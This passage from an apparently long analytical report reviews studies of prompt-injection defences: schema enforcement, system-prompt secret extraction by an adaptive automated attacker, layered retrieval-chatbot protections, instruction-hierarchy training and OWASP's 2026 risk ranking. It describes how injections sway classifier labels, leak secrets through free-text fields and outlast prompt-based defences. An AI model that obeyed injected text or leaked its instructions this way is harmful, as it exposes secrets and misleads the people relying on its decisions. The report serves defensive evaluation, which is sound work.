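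| The same tags and rule, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% |
| The same tags and rule, with the answer restricted to fixed choices | 33% |

The restricted version used the same tags and rule as the version that succeeded 15 percent of the time, so adding the restriction more than doubled the success rate. With 120 events per test, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 points, so the rise from 15 to 33 percent is probably real, but the rise from 15 to 22 percent could be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false claim tips a close decision when the model has few choices, but they did not test this.

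In this study, a program converted the model's answer to a fixed format after the model had written it. That differs from constrained decoding, so the result does not show that constrained decoding would raise the success rate. But both methods act after the model has read the attacker's text, and neither removes the text's influence on the decision.

The restriction did help with other tasks. When the model wrote summaries, an attack that imitated the end of the log succeeded 96 percent of the time without protection and 38 percent with tags and a choice of fixed templates. Averaged over all tasks and attacks, success fell from 26.6 percent with no protection to 11.8 percent with restricted answers, the lowest of the four averages. This average does not show that one attack became more successful.

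### Does an enforced schema defeat injection?

*Building Safer AI Agents with Structured Outputs*, an article by the security company Snyk, argues that an injection attack "fails architecturally" when the provider enforces a schema, because the injected instructions do not fit the structure.

The claim is right about structures that the schema forbids. An attacker may ask for a reply with extra fields for the system prompt and API keys, but the model cannot produce one if constrained decoding enforces a schema that forbids extra fields. Snyk also rightly distinguishes enforcing a schema this way from merely describing it in the prompt. Watson and colleagues' results suggest why the difference matters. Attacks that told the model to break the required structure succeeded in 61 to 71 percent of trials, depending on the task, although the schema prohibited extra fields. Constrained decoding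 would have stopped any change that the schema forbade.

Restricting output to a closed list also limits how much secret information each reply can disclose. A choice among four letters can carry at most two bits. The random string in the NEVAN audit contains about 95 bits (16 × log₂ 62), so even a model that fully followed the injected instructions would need at least 48 replies to disclose it.

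Snyk's own example schema could leak more, however, because its category field accepts any text. The schema is for an application that classifies customer feedback by a sentiment from a list of three, a category and a confidence score. Snyk writes that, at worst, the model will classify the attack itself, for instance as negative feedback in the category "spam". But the model could also put its system prompt in the category field. The application could prevent this by using a fixed list of categories.

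Even then, the attacker could try to change negative feedback to positive. Snyk acknowledges that a model can produce false content that passes validation, but describes this as a general weakness of models and does not connect it to injection. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' study wanted only a permitted label, and the note claiming certainty produced that label almost every time on three language models.

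The schema therefore protects the program that reads the output better than it protects the decision based on that output. A closed list of labels may almost completely stop an attacker from stealing a password through a classifier, but it does not prevent the approval of a fraudulent claim, because "approve" is an allowed label.

Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the output with several sources to catch false values. This works for a price or a chemical's hazard class, which another record may confirm. An essay mark usually has no such record, so checking it requires a second judgement, preferably from a person, because another language model that reads the same essay may follow the same injected instruction.

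## How well protections work and how often attacks are recorded

Protections either try to prevent an injection or only limit what it can do. For example, a person who checks an essay mark can correct the result of an injection, but cannot stop the injection from working on the LLM grader.

| Protection | Where it acts | Effect on an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | In the text the model reads | Makes success less likely |
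| Training in the instruction hierarchy | In the model | Makes success less likely |
| Input screening | Before the model | Blocks messages it recognises |
| Output filtering | Between the model and the user | Blocks some results of an injection that has already succeeded |
| Keeping secrets and authority away from the model | In the application's design | Limits what a successful injection can obtain or do |

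### Nine set-ups and one persistent attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker running on the same model tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to plan the next round. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups, one of which had no defence.

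A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each passage of seven or more words copied from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak. The researchers stopped the long test after 500 rounds, or earlier if a reply scored at least 0.9, which usually meant that it contained all three secrets.

| Defence | Messages sent before a reply scored 0.9 or more |
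|---|---|
| None | About 90 |
| Input screening by a list of patterns and a second model | About 390 |
| Rules against disclosure in the system prompt | About 490 |
| Tags around the user's text | About 840 |
| A statement that the system prompt outranks the user | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| All defences except the output filter | Never in 5,000; 23 minor leaks |
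| Output filter alone | Never in 5,000; no leaks |
| All defences, including the output filter | Never in 5,000; no leaks |

Short tests made the defences look much stronger. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had one minor leak in 250 messages. Deep and colleagues warn that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can seriously overestimate a defence. By their own figures, even 100 rounds would have been too few to extract the secrets protected by the two strongest prompt-based defences.

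The paper reports only one long run for each of the five defences that broke, so their order is less certain than it appears in the table. The longest-lasting defence survived about seven times as many rounds as the shortest. If every round had the same chance of breaking a defence, two equally strong defences would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The chance was probably not constant, because the attacker learned as it went, but one run each is still too little evidence for a developer to choose between these defences.

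Deep and colleagues ran the 500-round test three times for each of the two set-ups with an output filter and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. The filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the system prompt, and the scoring program checked for the same kind of match, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring program would miss a secret that the model reworded or disclosed indirectly.

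The test therefore confirms less than the headline claim of zero leaks. A text search finds an exact match regardless of what the user's message says, although a message can still get a model to ignore a rule. Exact matching protects a random password well, but it does much less to protect staff procedures like those the support assistant disclosed. Deep and colleagues also don't report testing how often the filter would block a harmless reply.

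The combination of defences without an output filter did better than the paper's conclusion implies. The researchers write that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, and this combination did leak 23 times. But its highest score was 0.10, and one complete secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the 5,000 messages extracted one. Together, the defences held for at least 500 rounds in a test that each had failed alone.

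Six of the seven researchers are affiliated with Swept AI, which sells testing and supervision of AI systems. The paper recommends keeping sensitive applications away from the public until tools such as Swept AI's have verified the applications' defences. That advice serves the company's interest, though developers can write the best-performing defence without buying anything.

### What training can add

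The statement that the system prompt outranks the user was ordinary text in the prompt, which is different from training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy. Such training can help a lot. In OpenAI's test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, it raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.83 to 0.95, which means failures fell from 17 in 100 to 5.

An attacker who can keep trying still has good odds. If the score were the chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the attacker would need 4 attempts for a better than even chance of success before the extra training (1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.53) and 14 after it (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and there may be a few conflicts that the model gets wrong every time, which an average score doesn't show. A developer who wants to know how long a secret would last needs to test with repeated, adaptive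 attempts.

Such scores also leave out failures in which the user's request does not visibly conflict with the developer's instructions. An application with a perfect score could still have a leak like the support assistant's, where the user only asked for a different format.

Deep and colleagues attacked three models with the makers' safety settings on and no added defence, and all three disclosed every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached the maximum score within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score of 0.90. The researchers attribute the delay to Claude's greater resistance. However, each model also generated the attacks against itself, so Claude may have taken longer partly because its attacks were less effective.

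The prompt in this comparison also had no added rule against disclosure, so the comparison is a poor test of whether the models would have obeyed one. NEVAN's prompt did have such a rule, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke it. But half of the models that kept NEVAN's secret were also OpenAI's, so the company's training may well help.

### Three layers around a retrieval chatbot

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of protection against direct and indirect injection.

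The first layer screens the user's message with a list of known patterns and a small trained classifier. The second scans the retrieved documents, labels each piece of text by its origin and tells the model which origins take priority. The third checks the reply for similarity to the system prompt, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's intended role, and can block the reply or refer it to a person.

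The priority rules in the second layer are also written in the prompt, not trained into the model. They rank retrieved documents above the user, whereas Wallace and colleagues ranked fetched content lowest. This ranking is questionable for a chatbot whose documents may include customers' reviews, although the rules forbid documents from overriding the developer.

The dataset contains 5,080 messages and documents, but most were used for training and tuning. The results come from 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries and are averaged over three old models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

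| Protection | Successful attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Document scan and labels | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input screening and output check | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Document scan, labels and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails, an existing open-source system | 35.1% | 8.4% |

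Ahmed and colleagues write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Their figures show otherwise. Used alone, the layers lowered the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6, while all three together lowered it by 60.1. A fairer comparison assumes that each layer stops the same share of whatever reaches it as it did alone:

71.4 × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17.3 percent

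The actual rate of 11.3 percent is lower, so the layers do seem to catch different attacks.

The output check has an advantage in this test because it used the same criteria as the scoring, similar to the advantage the output filter had in Deep and colleagues' study. Both treated a reply as a prompt leak when its similarity to the system prompt reached 0.85, and both used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content. The check would have missed any leaks or harmful replies that these tools can't recognise, and the statistics would have omitted them too.

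The full system's reported false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent is also hard to accept. The document scan, labels and output check together blocked or altered 7.4 percent of harmless queries. Adding input screening could block more of them, but it could prevent a false alarm in the later layers only by altering the query, which would itself count as a false alarm. The full system's rate should therefore be at least 7.4 percent. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because fewer injections reached the output check, but the harmless queries contained no injections.

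Even at a rate of 4.8 percent, interference with harmless messages would be a serious drawback where attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are attacks. At the study's rates, the full system would prevent about 600 successful attacks and interfere with about 48,000 harmless messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could gain. A shop whose chatbot has access only to public information might reasonably do without the system.

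Delay is a smaller problem. The three layers added a median of 61.2 milliseconds, and at most 97.4 milliseconds for 95 percent of queries, while the model typically takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues tested one request at a time, so the delay could be longer on a busy server.

The attacks in this study were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the protection. Input screening stopped a fair share of them, but it was the first defence to fail against Deep and colleagues' adaptive attacker. The 11.3 percent rate is therefore probably too optimistic for an attacker who studies the refusals and tries again.

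### Keeping secrets and authority away from the model

Neither study measured the effect of removing the secrets, because both needed something for the model to disclose. Like OWASP, Deep and colleagues still recommend removing them, and they propose that a separate service hold the credential and carry out sensitive operations for the model.

That service still has to check what the current user may do. Dave Hayes of the login software company FusionAuth told the software security company ReversingLabs that such permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. He also recommends credentials that give access only to what the application needs, expire quickly and can be revoked.

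OWASP prioritized this approach in the August 2026 edition of its list of risks to LLM applications. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by Invicti, another security company, quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. OWASP also tells developers to assume that users can discover the hidden context.

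Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, accepts the principle but fears that companies will respond by adding more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve all of an AI agent's behaviour in advance because it differs on every run, so companies would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. This makes sense for reversible mistakes. But a company can't recall a medical record after an attacker has read it, so for confidential data the limit has to be in place beforehand.

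### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Prompt injection stayed first in the 2026 list. In earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners chose the rankings by judgement alone. This time the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

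The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of each risk's final score and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders explained that one unreliable year of data should not outweigh the judgement of so many practitioners, but that a wide gap between the two should be able to move a risk up or down.

An invented example shows how much protection this gives a risk that practitioners rank first. If both sources scored each risk from 0 to 1, a risk with the highest vote and no incidents at all would get

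0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two thirds to overtake prompt injection, since 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 ≈ 0.75. Prompt injection's first place is therefore mainly evidence of what practitioners believe.

Rankings from the practitioner vote and the incident records were very similar for sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and similar for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The rankings differed most for misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records. It rose from ninth to seventh.

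System prompt leakage, now called hidden context exposure, moved from seventh to eighth. According to Invicti, the new entry presents exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, leaked tool descriptions can make a later injection more precise. Rehberger's use of the leaked Windsurf prompt fits this description.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list, even though OWASP widened the entry. It now includes terminals that act on control codes in a model's output and programs that automatically fetch links or images mentioned in a reply. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created an OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because applications had become safer. The ranking cannot show whether he is right, because a risk can fall in rank while incidents increase.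 The lower rank does not make the medical chatbot's flaw less serious for a developer whose page displays model output as markup.

### Why the count is low

OWASP says public databases record few clear cases of prompt injection because security teams work so hard against it, and that the databases therefore understate the risk. Invicti goes further and writes that low counts mean the defences are working. Neither provides data on how many attacks the defences stopped.

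The number of recorded incidents depends on several quantities:

*N* = *A* × *s* × *r* × *c*

Here *A* is the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed, *r* the share of successes that someone notices and reports publicly, and *c* the share of those reports classified as prompt injection. A low *N* does not show which of the four is small.

Effective prevention would mean a low *s*, which may be true of some well-defended products but is hard to believe of applications in general. Yang and colleagues extracted system prompts from 89 percent of 1,200 deployed applications, using requests from public collections. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP's explanation is more plausible if it refers to defences that limit the consequences, because nobody has a reason to report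 an injection that obtains nothing valuable.

The evidence for under-reporting (a low *r*) is more direct. If each of Yang and colleagues' 1,064 leaking applications had its own record, those records would equal about 16 percent of the incidents OWASP classified. Four of the six platforms gave the leaks no severity rating, and Quarkslab did not name its two clients. A flaw in a widely installed package such as LangChain gets an official number because many companies have to update it, whereas a company that fixes its own chatbot may have no reason to tell anyone.

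Vulnerability databases also record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. LangGrinch and the EmailGPT flaw both have official entries, but neither entry includes a report of a real attack. The 7,714 records are therefore a poor count of attacks, since they can include unexploited flaws and miss attacks that nobody published.

A low *c* is also likely, because an injection is often only the first step of an attack. If an injected instruction makes a chatbot disclose a customer's address, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under sensitive information disclosure. If the instruction makes an agent delete files, excessive agency fits as well as prompt injection. LangGrinch's official title refers to serialization, although LangChain's advisory calls prompt injection the most common attack route. If the classifiers gave each record only one category, they would file some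 prompt injections under the categories that describe their consequences, including the two on which the vote and the records agreed.

Finally, practitioners may overestimate the risk. Attackers may seldom use prompt injection because stolen passwords or ordinary software flaws are more profitable, which would mean a low *A*. Many successful injections also do little harm, as in the case of the one-dollar Chevrolet. Most known cases come from researchers looking for flaws, which is consistent with a low *A* but also with attackers who keep quiet. A high ranking could still be justified if successful attacks were rare but very damaging, and a count that weights all incidents equally doesn't show whether they are.

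OWASP's records could help test one of these explanations. Reviewers could reread a sample and list every cause of each incident instead of choosing one category. If prompt injection then appeared in many more records, the practice of assigning each incident to one category would explain part of the low count. Separating the other explanations would require logs of blocked and successful attempts from working applications, and a check of how many successful attempts were recorded in a public database.
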